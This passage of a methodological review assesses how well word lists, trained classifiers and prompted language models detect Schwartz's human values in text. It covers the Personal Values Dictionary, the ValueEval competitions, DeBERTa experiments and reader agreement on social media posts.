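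Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared the PVD with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories such as family, anger and work. The PVD's tradition score correlated at .79 with LIWC's religion score, and its benevolence score correlated at .57 with LIWC's family score. Two word lists can agree just because they count the same words, so these correlations are weak evidence that the PVD measures values. They do suggest that, in these texts, a high tradition score usually reflects a lot of religious language and a high benevolence score often reflects a lot of writing about family.

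### Turning counts into scores

To score a text, a program counts the words for each value and divides each count by the length of the text. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains 12 tradition words, 8 universalism words and 20 words spread over the other eight values. Tradition words make up 1.2 per cent of the text and universalism words 0.8 per cent. Words for all ten values make up 4 per cent, an average of 0.4 per cent per value. Centring subtracts that average from each value's percentage, so tradition scores +0.8 percentage points and universalism +0.4.

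The published description of the PVD is less clear, defining the final score as a value's frequency "minus frequency of all value-related words in the text". Taken literally, this would subtract the full 4 per cent, giving −2.8 for tradition and −3.2 for universalism. Ponizovskiy and colleagues liken the step to centring questionnaire scores, so they probably mean to subtract the average.

The choice does not affect the gap between two values in one text, but it can change comparisons between authors. A second text of the same length might also have 12 tradition words, but 80 value words in all. Subtracting the average gives it a tradition score of +0.4, half the first text's score. Subtracting the total gives it −6.8, so most of the difference between the two authors would come from how many value words they use overall.

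*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) seems to use a third method, dividing each value's count by the count of all value words, since its average adjusted scores for the ten values add up to about 1. This method would give tradition .30 in the first text and .15 in the second. Readers therefore can't compare PVD scores across studies unless each study states its formula.

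Another problem is that short texts contain few value words. In one of their studies, Fischer and colleagues scored stories that averaged 304 words per student. About 16 of those words were in the PVD, spread across ten values. Tradition and conformity each averaged about a third of a word per student, so most students must have scored zero on each. The other students' scores often differed by only one word.

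### Why "safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security

The PVD includes favourable and unfavourable words for each value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues expect people who care about security to write both "safe" and "dangerous" more often. This is reasonable because people who want to be safe look out for threats. A mother who keeps warning her neighbours about a dangerous junction is expressing concern for security, and a list of only favourable words would miss it.

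However, a PVD score does not show whether the writer favours or opposes a value. A motorcyclist who writes that a safe life is not worth living still raises his security score. The score is therefore closer to a measure of relevance, and it shows what someone values only to the extent that people write more about what they favour than about what they oppose.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested whether the essay scores would match the authors' questionnaires better if the counts took account of words such as "not", "very" and "but". The average correlation fell slightly, from .16 to .14, and the correlation for security rose only from .00 to .02. This was a preliminary test with simple rules, but it suggests that negation is not the main difficulty. The motorcyclist's sentence, for example, can express opposition to security without negating the word "safe".

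Words can also fail to express the value the dictionary lists them under. The PVD lists "act" under self-direction, which would distort the scores of anyone writing about the theatre. In American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, Democrats used more universalism words and fewer tradition words than Republicans, consistent with surveys of voters. But they also used fewer self-direction words. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that Republicans use "freedom" and "liberty" to defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership. If so, the dictionary counts arguments for conservation as support for openness to change.

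### The same people's writing and questionnaires

Two of the collections behind the PVD, the essays by 767 people recruited online and a set of Facebook status updates, included authors who had also completed the Schwartz Value Survey. Fischer and colleagues later ran three similar comparisons with students in New Zealand, using the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In the first study, students told two stories, one about a positive experience and one about a great challenge. In the second, they described seven important memories. In the third, they made up stories about four ambiguous pictures, such as one of a boxer or one of a couple by a river.

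The table shows how strongly each value's word score correlated with the same value in the authors' questionnaires. The first two columns use centred scores. The last three use raw scores, which on average agreed slightly better with the students' answers than centred scores did.

| Value | Essays on values and activities | Facebook updates | Two life stories | Seven memories | Picture stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
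| Self-direction | .23 | .11 | .00 | .11 | .02 |
| Stimulation | .12 | .11 | .00 | .25 | .02 |
| Hedonism | .22 | .10 | .06 | .09 | −.06 |
| Achievement | .17 | .10 | −.07 | .23 | .07 |
| Power | −.02 | −.04 | .13 | .13 | −.01 |
| Security | .00 | .02 | .05 | −.02 | −.03 |
| Conformity | .07 | −.05 | .15 | −.02 | −.03 |
| Tradition | .31 | .16 | .16 | .08 | .04 |
| Benevolence | .18 | .07 | .09 | .14 | .15 |
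| Universalism | .29 | .14 | .09 | .25 | −.07 |
| Average | .16 | .07 | .07 | .12 | .01 |

In the essays, seven of the ten correlations were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, and these ranged from .12 to .31. On Facebook, six were significant, ranging from .10 to .16. The correlations were presumably higher in the essays because one of the two tasks was to write about one's values, which is unusual outside a study. The highest correlation for Facebook posts was .16, for tradition. Squaring it shows that word counts account for less than 3 per cent of the differences in how much people say they value tradition.

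Measurement error in the questionnaire explains little of why the correlations are so low. Even if the reliability of the Schwartz Value Survey were as low as .61, correcting for it would raise the average correlation for essays only from .16 to about .20.

Counts of power, security and conformity words did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of those values in either the essays or the Facebook posts. People who used more power or security words tended to rate self-direction higher, with correlations between .10 and .19. Benevolence words in the essays correlated with benevolence ratings at .18, but also with conformity at .19 and self-direction at −.28.

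Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate that social pressure is the cause. On their account, people are expected to praise kindness, but talking openly about power is frowned upon, so those who talk about it may be the ones who care least about convention. Whatever the reason, a high count of security words is not evidence that the writer values security.

In all three New Zealand studies, the correlation for security was near zero. The results for the other values are less clear. With 106 to 152 students in each study, a correlation has to reach roughly .16 to .19 to be statistically significant, and few did. The picture stories, which psychologists have traditionally used to reveal motives that people don't report, had almost no relation to the questionnaires.

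The task also affected which values appeared, so a score can reflect the task as much as the person. Achievement was among the three most frequent values in all three sets of texts but never among the top three in the students' own ratings. Fischer and colleagues point out that stories about one's life often involve overcoming obstacles, and the first study had explicitly asked for a challenge.

Researchers can also ask whether word counts put one person's ten values in the right order. In the PVD study, the average correlation between a person's text profile and questionnaire profile was .41 for essays and .33 for Facebook. Most people rank values similarly, which inflates these correlations. Ponizovskiy and colleagues therefore subtracted the average profile and compared only each person's deviations from it. This "distinctive" similarity was .20 for essays and .10 for Facebook.

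For comparison, they cite a study by Dobewall and others in which someone close to a person filled in a questionnaire about that person's values, and the distinctive similarity was .66. The Facebook figure also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of .38. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, about four in ten users had a negative similarity, meaning their word counts tended to run opposite to their questionnaire answers.

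Comparisons between groups are more reliable than comparisons between individuals, because individual errors can average out. Women used more benevolence words and fewer power words than men, which agrees with surveys. They also used fewer universalism words, although surveys find that women value universalism more. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that this may be because discussions of broad social issues are less welcoming to women. Averaging over more people would not remove this kind of error, because it affects the whole group in the same direction. Lexicon studies that compare countries, such as Shen, Wilson and Mihalcea's study of value-related themes in blogs from around the world, could have the same problem.

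### Predicting values from everyday vocabulary

A person's values might also show in words that have no obvious connection with those values. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Individuals’ Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, recruited 799 Reddit users who completed the 21-portrait questionnaire and had written at least 100 posts or comments. They collected each user's most recent posts and comments, up to 1,000 per person, and half the users had written more than about 15,500 words. They measured how often each user used words from LIWC's categories, which cover pronouns and swearing as well as topics such as health. Because the ten values had low reliability in this sample, they predicted the four higher-order values and hedonism.

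Many of the links were plausible. People who gave high ratings to openness to change swore more and wrote less about family. Those who gave high ratings to self-transcendence used more words such as "we", and more words about health and worry, perhaps because they gave more advice. But no single word category correlated with a value at more than about .18.

Chen and colleagues next combined the categories in regressions, which find the weighting that best predicts each questionnaire score. The regressions accounted for 13.8 to 18.2 per cent of the variation in the five scores, and predicted and actual scores correlated at .35 to .41. The researchers also trained classifiers to label people as above or below the median on each value, but these performed only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of .56 to .61, where guessing gives .50.

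The two results look further apart than they are, partly because they use different scales. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of .35 to .41 correspond to an AUC of about .66 to .69 for telling the upper half from the lower, which is still well above what the classifiers achieved.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the researchers tested the two methods. They evaluated the classifiers by cross-validation, training on nine-tenths of the users, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every user had been predicted. They describe no such step for the regressions, which seem to have been scored on the same people they were fitted to. A regression with many predictors fits chance patterns in its data as well as real ones. With about fifty word categories and 799 people, even random numbers in place of the word counts would appear to explain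 about 6 per cent of the variation.

The loss on new people is larger still, because weights fitted to chance patterns add errors to the predictions. A standard correction lowers the 13.8 to 18.2 per cent to roughly 2 to 7 per cent. The AUCs of .56 to .61 give almost the same range, as they correspond to correlations of about .13 to .25, or 2 to 6 per cent of the variation. These figures may be slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues tried many classifiers and reported the best one for each value. On the other hand, sorting people into two halves discards information, which may have made the classifiers less accurate. The cross-validated figures are still the better guide to how well everyday vocabulary predicts a stranger's values.

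Predictions of this kind may also transfer badly between communities. Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, studied 125 students in Singapore who completed the Schwartz Value Survey and shared their Facebook archives. They tested IBM Watson's Personality Insights, a commercial service that estimated Schwartz-related values from text. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, its model was trained on users' survey answers and Twitter feeds. Its AUC for the five broad values ranged from .47 to .59. With so few students, none of these figures is clearly different from guessing. A model like Chen's, trained on the Singapore data with all of LIWC's categories, did no better overall, at .44 to .62.

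Silva and colleagues then expanded LIWC with words such as "chim" ("difficult") from Singlish, the local variety of English. They also used information from people's profiles, and used the predictions for some values to help predict others, in line with the value circle. Their final model reached .72 to .87, far above Chen and colleagues' best result.

These results need checking on new people. Much of the improvement came before Silva and colleagues added any Singlish. Cutting the post features to the best 15 LIWC categories for each value alone raised the AUC to between .67 and .72. They chose 15 because it gave the best results on the same 125 students. With so many options and so few people, some combination will look good by chance, and cross-validation does not fully protect against this if researchers also use it to choose the settings.

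### Is the questionnaire the poor measure?

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue that disagreement between text and questionnaire should count against the questionnaire, rather than against the text as it has so far. They think questionnaires capture people's theories about themselves, sorted into categories the researcher has chosen. Someone asked what guides her life might answer that she wants to be a good mother, but the Schwartz Value Survey only lets her rate the abstract items it offers.

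Their first study produced the essays that Ponizovskiy and colleagues later reused. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about their most important values, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also completed the Schwartz Value Survey. The researchers used a program to find words that tended to occur together in the essays, rather than looking for Schwartz's values. This produced 16 themes in the values essays, including religion, empathy, honesty, work and family, and 27 in the activity essays, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

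Some themes were related to questionnaire scores in ways that make sense. People who wrote more about religion rated tradition higher and self-direction lower, and people who wrote more about honesty rated benevolence slightly higher. But these relations were much weaker than Boyd and colleagues would expect between two measures of the same thing.

They illustrate the mismatch with "Participant Z", who wrote about keeping a moral standing, working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. In their view, his questionnaire scores revealed no strong or coherent values, while his text clearly emphasised work and personal growth. The example is less convincing than it looks, because his questionnaire scores are quite informative, with self-direction at the top (+0.88) and power far below everything else (−1.72). His text scores are also based on an essay of only about 84 words, so his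 work score of 4.76 per cent, against a sample average of 1.10, comes from four words.

The main argument is that if values guide what people do, the better measure of values should predict more of their behaviour. Boyd and colleagues counted how many of the 27 activity themes had at least a small relation (1 per cent of the variation or more) to each measure. The questionnaire was related to six themes and the values essays to 14. They then counted the same value themes in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, and drew a new set of themes from those updates to represent what people did and thought about. The value themes again had many more links to these new themes than the questionnaire did, which 1,260 of the users had completed.

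But in both studies the "behaviour" was also something people wrote. Someone who describes her values in terms of church and family is likely to mention church and family when describing her week, because people return to the same subjects and words. This would make what people wrote about their values a better predictor of what they wrote about their behaviour than a questionnaire, even if the text and the questionnaire measured values equally well. The problem is greater on Facebook, where both sets of themes came from the same updates. The researchers removed words that appeared in both sets, but that would not help if a person who writes "faith" also tends to write "worship". There were also 16 themes but only ten questionnaire values, so there were more chances of finding a link with the text.

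Boyd and colleagues had also given the participants in the first study a fixed list of questions about recent behaviour, and they say the answers corresponded very strongly with the activity essays. This suggests that people described their week accurately, but it does not show that the values essays would still outperform the questionnaire if the data on behaviour came from a source other than the person's own writing, such as purchase records or observation.

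Ponizovskiy and colleagues, including Boyd himself, replied when they introduced the PVD. They accept that themes drawn from a set of texts describe those texts better than Schwartz's categories do, which they say is unsurprising because the themes were fitted to the texts. But they argue that such themes mix people's values with peculiarities of the material. The Facebook data, for example, produced a theme about the game Farmville. Different texts will produce different themes, so findings will not accumulate across studies. A dictionary based on a fixed theory explains less, but its results can be compared across studies.

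They partly agree with the earlier paper about the low correlations. They regard references to values as a form of behaviour, and suggest treating them as "an indicator on its own merit" that complements questionnaires without replacing them. This describes the counts fairly, but it removes the main test of whether they measure a person's values. No result could count against the dictionary if agreement with the questionnaire is taken as support for it and disagreement is taken to show only that text is different.

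Ratings by people who know someone well match that person's questionnaire answers much more closely than word counts do. This suggests that the questionnaire records more than people's private theories about themselves, which others would have trouble reproducing. The comparison is imperfect, because both groups filled in similar forms and friends may have heard and believed the same self-description. Still, the questionnaire has better support than any of these word-based methods for estimating what an individual holds important. A dictionary meant to describe the values a text expresses should be tested against what readers find in the text, not against the author's questionnaire, and none of these studies asked readers.

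## Classifiers trained to detect values in sentences

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled with values, so it can pick up phrasing that the makers of a word list did not include. Researchers also test classifiers against such labels, which suits expressed values better than a comparison with the writer's questionnaire answers. As of 2026, classifiers recognise a few values well, but their average F1 across the nineteen refined values is only about .33.

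### From labelled sentences to a value detector

Building these classifiers starts with an annotation scheme, which defines the values and the rules for assigning them. Annotators mark the values they find in each sentence, giving it nineteen yes-or-no labels, one per value. For example, "We need to do more to protect the environment", a sentence from one project's guidelines, is labeled yes for "universalism: nature" and no for the other eighteen values.

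Most researchers then take an encoder, a language model that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. Examples include BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers add a final layer with one output per value and fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on the labelled sentences. Each output is a separate probability, so the model can assign a sentence several values or none. Training adjusts the model to bring these probabilities closer to the annotators' labels. Researchers keep some sentences out of training, using some to choose settings (the validation set) and others for the final evaluation (the test set).

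A threshold, .5 by default, turns a classifier's probability into a yes or a no. This default works badly for rare values. Suppose a classifier gives ten sentences a probability of .3 for humility. If its probabilities are accurate, three of the ten express humility, but the default threshold flags none of them.

The formula for F1 shows why a lower threshold helps. F1 can also be written as:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all true cases)

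Flagging one more sentence that has probability p of expressing the value adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. A classifier with an F1 of .30 should therefore flag sentences with probabilities down to about .15, as long as its probabilities are accurate.

### What the training labels mean

ValueNet, which Liang Qiu and colleagues released in 2022, is a dataset of short everyday scenarios. Each is labelled as for, against or neutral towards one of the ten basic values, so a model trained on the dataset can learn whether a text supports or opposes a value, as well as whether the value is relevant.

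Other datasets consist of arguments. Webis-ArgValues-22 has 5,270 arguments, 95 per cent of them from the United States. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) expanded it to 9,324. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance, which is whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. For example, one premise opposes ending economic sanctions because sanctions provide security and ensure that citizens get fair treatment. Its value labels are *societal security* and *universalism: concern*.

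Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered a yes-or-no question about each of 54 specific values, such as "be just" or "be humble". The 4,780 new arguments required 774,360 answers. A program combined the three crowdworkers' answers into one, and the researchers checked 727 arguments themselves, including those where the program's result was inconclusive. The combined labels don't show where crowdworkers disagreed. That information matters more for social media posts, where Epstein and colleagues found low agreement between readers.

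The 54 values belong to twenty categories. Nineteen are the refined values in Schwartz's theory. The twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", is not in the theory and covers being logical and having an objective view. People who argue often appeal to logic, so this category may reflect how arguments are usually written more than what their writers consider important.

SemEval-2023 Task 4, a competition also known as ValueEval'23, used the dataset. Thirty-nine teams took part, and the best system reached an average F1 of .56. The highest F1 for any single category was .87, for universalism: nature, while no system exceeded .39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. About 80 per cent of the arguments in the main test set came from a collection in which people had argued about set topics, and they covered only ten of those topics. The organisers kept these topics out of the training data,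 but ten is still a small number for judging how well a system detects values in general.

The Touché laboratory's 2024 competition switched to news articles and political manifestos. Its English version contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents, 89 per cent of them news. Only 14 per cent of the sentences were originally in English, and the rest are machine translations from eight languages, including Turkish, Dutch and Hebrew. About half the sentences have no value label, and only 6 per cent have more than one.

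Annotators also marked whether a sentence presents the value as attained or constrained. This label can differ from the writer's stance. Annotators would presumably mark nature as constrained in a sentence saying that a factory has poisoned a river, even if an environmentalist wrote it. The 2026 experiments on these data merge the attained and constrained labels, so their classifiers detect only whether a value is relevant to a sentence.

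The best English system in 2024 had an average F1 of about .28, half the winning score in 2023. The scores are not comparable, because a sentence contains less evidence than a whole argument and most values are much rarer in the 2024 news sentences than in the 2023 arguments. "Be just" alone applies to 24 per cent of the 2023 arguments, while the most common of the nineteen values in 2024, societal security, applies to fewer than 9 per cent of sentences.

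### How much a single sentence reveals

In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) returned to the 2024 data with models small enough for one ordinary graphics card. They first trained DeBERTa to decide whether a sentence expresses any value. It reached an F1 of .73, compared with .67 for a program that flags every sentence, since 51 per cent of the test sentences express a value. They conclude that the presence of values is reliably learnable from single sentences, but the gain of .06 over that baseline is weaker evidence for this than the score of .73 suggests.

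By contrast, scores on the nineteen-value task look poor partly because the values are so rare. A program that assigned every value to every sentence would have a macro-F1 of about .06, based on the values' frequencies in the test set. DeBERTa scored .282 with the default threshold, which matches the best English competition entry. Lowering the threshold to about .30, chosen on the validation set, raised its score to .315 without retraining. The same adjustment raised RoBERTa's score from .267 to .309.

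Nothing else Yeste and Rosso tried helped as much. Adding the two preceding sentences, LIWC word counts or automatically detected topics raised the score by .005 or less, which is within the variation between training runs. Averaging the probabilities of three differently trained classifiers produced the best result, .332. A reported gain of two or three points over an older system may therefore come entirely from a better threshold.

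### Predicting the broader values first

The four higher-order values are more common than the nineteen refined ones, so they should be easier to detect. A program could first decide whether a sentence concerns conservation, for example, and check for tradition or societal security only if it does. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tested this idea with these four values and four broader groups that each cover about half the circle of values: growth, self-protection, personal focus and social focus.

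Some of the broad groups were fairly easy to detect. The average F1 was .58 for growth and self-protection, .51 for self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and only .42 for openness to change and conservation. In the last pair, openness scored .34 and conservation .50. Openness appears in about 8 per cent of sentences and conservation in about 20 per cent, which probably explains much of the difference between their scores.

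Using these predictions as a gate for the refined values did not reliably improve results in any of the eight groups. For the values in the growth group, the best gated system scored .271 and the best ungated one .286. For self-protection, the scores were .306 and .321. A gate can remove false flags, but it can also remove correct ones, and it cannot add any new ones. If a classifier finds 60 per cent of tradition sentences and the gate lets through 80 per cent of those, only 48 per cent remain.

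A filter that removes sentences expressing no value can look much better than it is if researchers evaluate only the sentences that pass it. When Yeste and Rosso applied such a filter before classifying sentences into broad groups of values, the validation score for growth and self-protection rose from .58 to .77. That evaluation left out the sentences the filter had rejected, which include many that are easy to classify as negative and some that do express a value. On the full test set, the score was .58 with or without the filter.

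The study also credits threshold tuning with raising the score for social and personal focus from .41 to .57. However, tuning the basic classifier raised it only to .43, and the models that scored .57 also had additional features. The increase from .41 to .57 therefore does not show how much tuning contributed.

### More context, larger models and written definitions

A sentence such as "This cannot go on" may express a value that only the rest of the article makes clear. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, also by Yeste and Rosso, tested three inputs: the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two sentences on either side, and as much of the document as would fit. Yeste and Rosso fine-tuned two sizes of a newer DeBERTa and gave three larger language models only instructions and definitions.

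They also wrote a knowledge base of 58 entries, with definitions of the values, advice on when to assign them, and contrasts between values that are easily confused. For each input, a search added the two entries closest to it in meaning. The table shows macro-F1 without and with these entries.

| Model | Sentence | Window | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (184 million parameters) | .260 → .273 | .280 → .301 | .285 → .314 |
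| DeBERTa large (435 million) | .242 → .258 | .207 → .231 | .280 → .294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | .198 → .219 | .194 → .217 | .181 → .202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | .215 → .241 | .193 → .218 | .171 → .194 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | .208 → .236 | .216 → .241 | .202 → .220 |

The full document helped both encoders but lowered the scores of the prompted models, which had not been trained to pick out the relevant parts of an article. Larger models were not reliably better in either group. The larger DeBERTa did worse than the smaller one in every condition, and Mistral Large's best score was no higher than Qwen's, despite Mistral Large having many more parameters.

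The added entries helped every model, with gains of .013 to .030. To find out why, the researchers replaced the two relevant entries with two random ones. Given whole documents, DeBERTa scored .285 with no entries, .311 with random ones and .314 with relevant ones, so nearly all its gain came from training with descriptions of values, whether or not they were relevant. Gemma's prompt already defined every value. Random entries added almost nothing when Gemma was given whole documents, and it improved only when the entries were relevant to the sentence.

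Even relevant entries can lead to wrong labels. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its living standards. Given only the sentence, DeBERTa labelled it benevolence: caring. Given the document and two entries on societal security as well, it correctly labelled it societal security. In the same article, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa had correctly labelled this sentence conformity: rules, but with the entries it wrongly added societal security. Of the sentences whose labels changed when DeBERTa received the entries, 23 per cent became fully correct and 20 per cent were no longer fully correct.

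These gains are also smaller than the differences between training methods. The best score in the table, .314, came from a classifier given the whole document and the added entries. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, an older version of DeBERTa scored .315 on the same test sentences without either. The experiment shows that context and definitions improve a particular classifier, but not that a system needs them to reach this score.

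### Putting the circle into the model

A standard classifier treats the nineteen values as unrelated, so confusing tradition with conformity counts as the same error as confusing it with stimulation. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tried to make use of the value circle. They spaced the values evenly around it and defined the distance between two values as:

distance = 2 ÷ 19 × number of steps between them, going the shorter way round

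Immediate neighbours are therefore about .11 apart, and values nine steps apart, the maximum, are .95 apart.

They first used these distances in training, by penalising the classifier for giving probability to values far from the correct ones. The true order of the values made no clear difference, with a macro-F1 of .296, compared with .293 for ordinary training and .295 for a circle with the values in random order. Another version, which treated nearby values as partly correct, reduced the score to .165.

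The second method keeps the trained classifier unchanged but changes how a program chooses the final labels. The program compares possible sets of labels and picks the one with the highest total score. Each value in a set adds the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of its threshold, where log-odds means ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each pair of immediate neighbours adds up to .1, a pair two steps apart adds less, and a pair eight or nine steps apart subtracts .2.

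Suppose a sentence clearly expresses power: dominance, and the classifier also gives universalism: concern a probability of .32, just above the threshold of .30. The evidence for universalism is about .09, which is less than the penalty, so the program drops it. At a probability of .40, the evidence would be about .44, and the program would keep both values. The program can therefore still assign opposing values to the same sentence, which it must do to handle texts about conflicts between values.

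The method changed the labels of only 2.5 per cent of test sentences, and macro-F1 stayed at .294. Yeste and Rosso had chosen the settings to preserve F1, and looked for improvement in a combined error measure of how well the labels and errors fit the circle. This measure, for which lower is better, fell from .563 to .548. It stayed at about .563 with a random order or with distances based on which labels occur together in the training data. The order of the values clearly affects this measure, but the measure improves when labels agree with the circle, so the result does not show that readers would find the new labels more accurate.

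They used the 2012 order of the values and did not try the corrected one, in which universalism and benevolence swap places. A comparison with the corrected order would be more informative than one with a random order.

A classifier that favours neighbouring values and discourages opposite ones will tend to produce Schwartz's circle whatever the texts are like. Researchers studying online communities who want to test whether values in text follow this structure therefore need labels from a classifier built without this assumption.

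### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

In each of these studies, the best fine-tuned encoder outscored the best prompted model, even though the prompted models were much larger. But Mistral Large outscored one encoder, the larger DeBERTa, when both read a window of sentences. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the best prompted model was Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. It scored .238 when the prompt contained twenty labelled examples and a separate classifier had filtered out sentences without values. Three DeBERTa models together scored .332. Gemma scored about the same as before, .236, when it was partly retrained on the labelled sentences.

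The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to a model's scores. Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored from .087 to .177 on the validation set across four prompts asking for the same labels. A prompt with a one-line definition of each value worked best for three of the four models tested. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored .215 on single sentences in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* and .243 in *Beyond Independent Labels*, where the prompt explained that a value counts whether the sentence presents it as attained or constrained.

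The comparison favours the encoders in two ways. First, they trained on 44,758 sentences labelled under the same scheme as the test set, so they could learn the annotators' habits, including when to assign no value. Annotators assigned an average of .58 values per sentence, while Qwen assigned 1.07. When the prompt also described the value circle, Qwen assigned 1.50, even though that prompt included a warning against combining opposing values. Second, encoders produce probabilities, so a researcher can adjust the threshold for assigning a value, whereas the prompted models produced only a list of values.

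All the prompted models were open models from 2024 or early 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, and these experiments do not show how well they would do. It is also unclear how high any system could score, because some of the classifiers' "errors" are defensible readings that the annotators did not choose.

Prompted models can also help when combined with encoders, because they make different mistakes. For the values in the self-protection group, adding a language model to a set of DeBERTa classifiers raised the score from .342 to .353.

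### Which values classifiers miss

Rare values are generally the hardest to detect. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, the eight values that appear in fewer than 2 per cent of sentences had an average F1 of .24, and the six that appear in more than 4 per cent averaged .40. But frequency explains only part of the difference. The table compares DeBERTa's scores from that study with the best score that any model achieved in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*

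| Refined value | Share of test sentences | F1 from the sentence alone | Best F1 in the context study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | .58 | .59 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | .47 | .46 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | .22 | .21 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | .15 | .13 |
| Humility | 0.2% | .02 | .18 |

Nature and tradition are rare but easy to detect because they have their own vocabulary, such as climate and conservation for nature, and religion, custom and heritage for tradition. "Self-direction: action" is more common than either, but people can express it while writing about almost anything, from housing to divorce, without using a word such as "freedom". Yeste and Rosso suggest that more labelled examples would improve detection of humility but might not improve detection of self-direction much. The humility scores are very uncertain because the test set contains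 only about thirty sentences that express humility.

Classifiers do best on the values most closely tied to a topic. The same was true of the Personal Values Dictionary, whose tradition score largely reflected religious language. A classifier may easily recognise tradition in a sentence about church attendance but miss it in one about keeping a grandmother's shop as she left it.

Whether a sentence expresses a value sometimes depends on its context. Giving DeBERTa the whole document raised F1 by .10 for hedonism and by .09 for face and tradition. For instance, a sentence saying that a minister declined to comment could concern face, but only if the article is about a scandal. Definitions of the values helped most with benevolence (caring), stimulation and face, where the difficulty is more often deciding what the value includes.

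Classifiers also confuse neighbouring values on the circle, such as caring with concern for all people, or societal security with obedience to rules. In such cases both labels may be reasonable. The overall tendency to confuse neighbours is modest. Allowing for how often the classifier made errors on each value, Yeste and Rosso found a rank correlation of −.18 between the distance between two values and how often the classifier confused them. The ten most readily confused pairs were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with the 5 expected by chance. Grouping neighbours into higher-order values would remove some of these errors, but many are between values in different groups.

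### Moving a classifier from arguments to other text

People who study forums or chatbots rarely have labelled examples of the text that interests them, so they often use a classifier trained on other text. Borenstein and colleagues, for example, trained their Reddit classifiers on existing datasets. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added test arguments from the New York Times and the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts, so that classifiers could be tested on different kinds of text. In the 2023 competition, systems generally did worse on these arguments than on the main test set.

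One reason is that values differ in frequency between sources. "Be just" applies to 25 per cent of the arguments from the largest source but only 2.5 per cent of those from the Nahj al-Balagha, while "be holding religious faith" rises from 5 to 10 per cent. A classifier learns how common each value is as well as how people express it, so it will tend to predict "be just" too often and "be holding religious faith" too rarely in the Nahj al-Balagha.

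How often a value appears in a text affects how reliable a classifier's flags are, even if the classifier recognises each value equally well everywhere. For example, a classifier might find half of all tradition sentences and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. In 10,000 news sentences, 500 of them about tradition, it would produce 250 correct flags and 95 false ones. In 10,000 forum sentences, 100 of them about tradition, it would produce 50 correct flags and 99 false ones, so most of its forum flags would be wrong. Tradition is five times as common in the news sentences, but the classifier would flag it only 2.3 times as often there.

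In the 2024 data, values appear in 28 per cent of the sentences originally written in English and 54 per cent of the translated ones. DeBERTa's F1 was .254 on the English sentences and .320 on the translated ones. When Yeste and Rosso drew samples of translated sentences with the same number of values per sentence as the English ones, the gap disappeared. A classifier's F1 can therefore differ considerably between two sets of text just because values are more frequent in one of them, so a published score is a poor guide to its accuracy on text where values are rarer.

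Arguments also differ from posts in form. Each item in the Touché23 data has an explicit conclusion, and its largest source includes only arguments that at least half of the raters considered high quality. A forum post may be a joke or part of a quarrel, and often has no conclusion. The labels for arguments also require a favourable stance, unlike the merged 2024 labels.

The accuracy that newer classifiers lose when applied to a new kind of text is largely unmeasured. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* leaves the question to future work, partly because the labels of different datasets do not correspond one to one. It is safest to have people label a sample of the new text and to check the classifier's accuracy on each value separately, including how often it flags a value that is absent.

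Another option is to train the classifier on social media posts from the start. *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) used a language model to label posts and then trained an encoder on those labels. This avoids having to transfer a classifier from arguments to posts, but the encoder can learn the language model's mistakes. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026), an earlier project on the Russian social network VKontakte, also trained a classifier on a language model's labels and found that the classifier overestimated openness to change. Collecting more posts would not remove this error.

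## Whether readers agree on which values a post expresses

A classifier's score depends on labels from people, who often see different values in the same text. Epstein and colleagues had Americans rate ordinary social media posts on the nineteen refined values, and two readers' ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only .20. A language model trained on the raters' shared judgements matched individual readers better than other readers did, and adjusting it to each reader improved the match slightly. It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is a real difference in perception.

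### Nineteen ratings for each post

In May 2024 the researchers recruited 281 social media users, chosen to resemble the US population. The users installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their X feeds. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to filter out posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for annotators, and to give the rest rough value ratings so that they could include enough posts about rare values. The final 5,211 posts are therefore clearer and richer in values than those in a typical feed.

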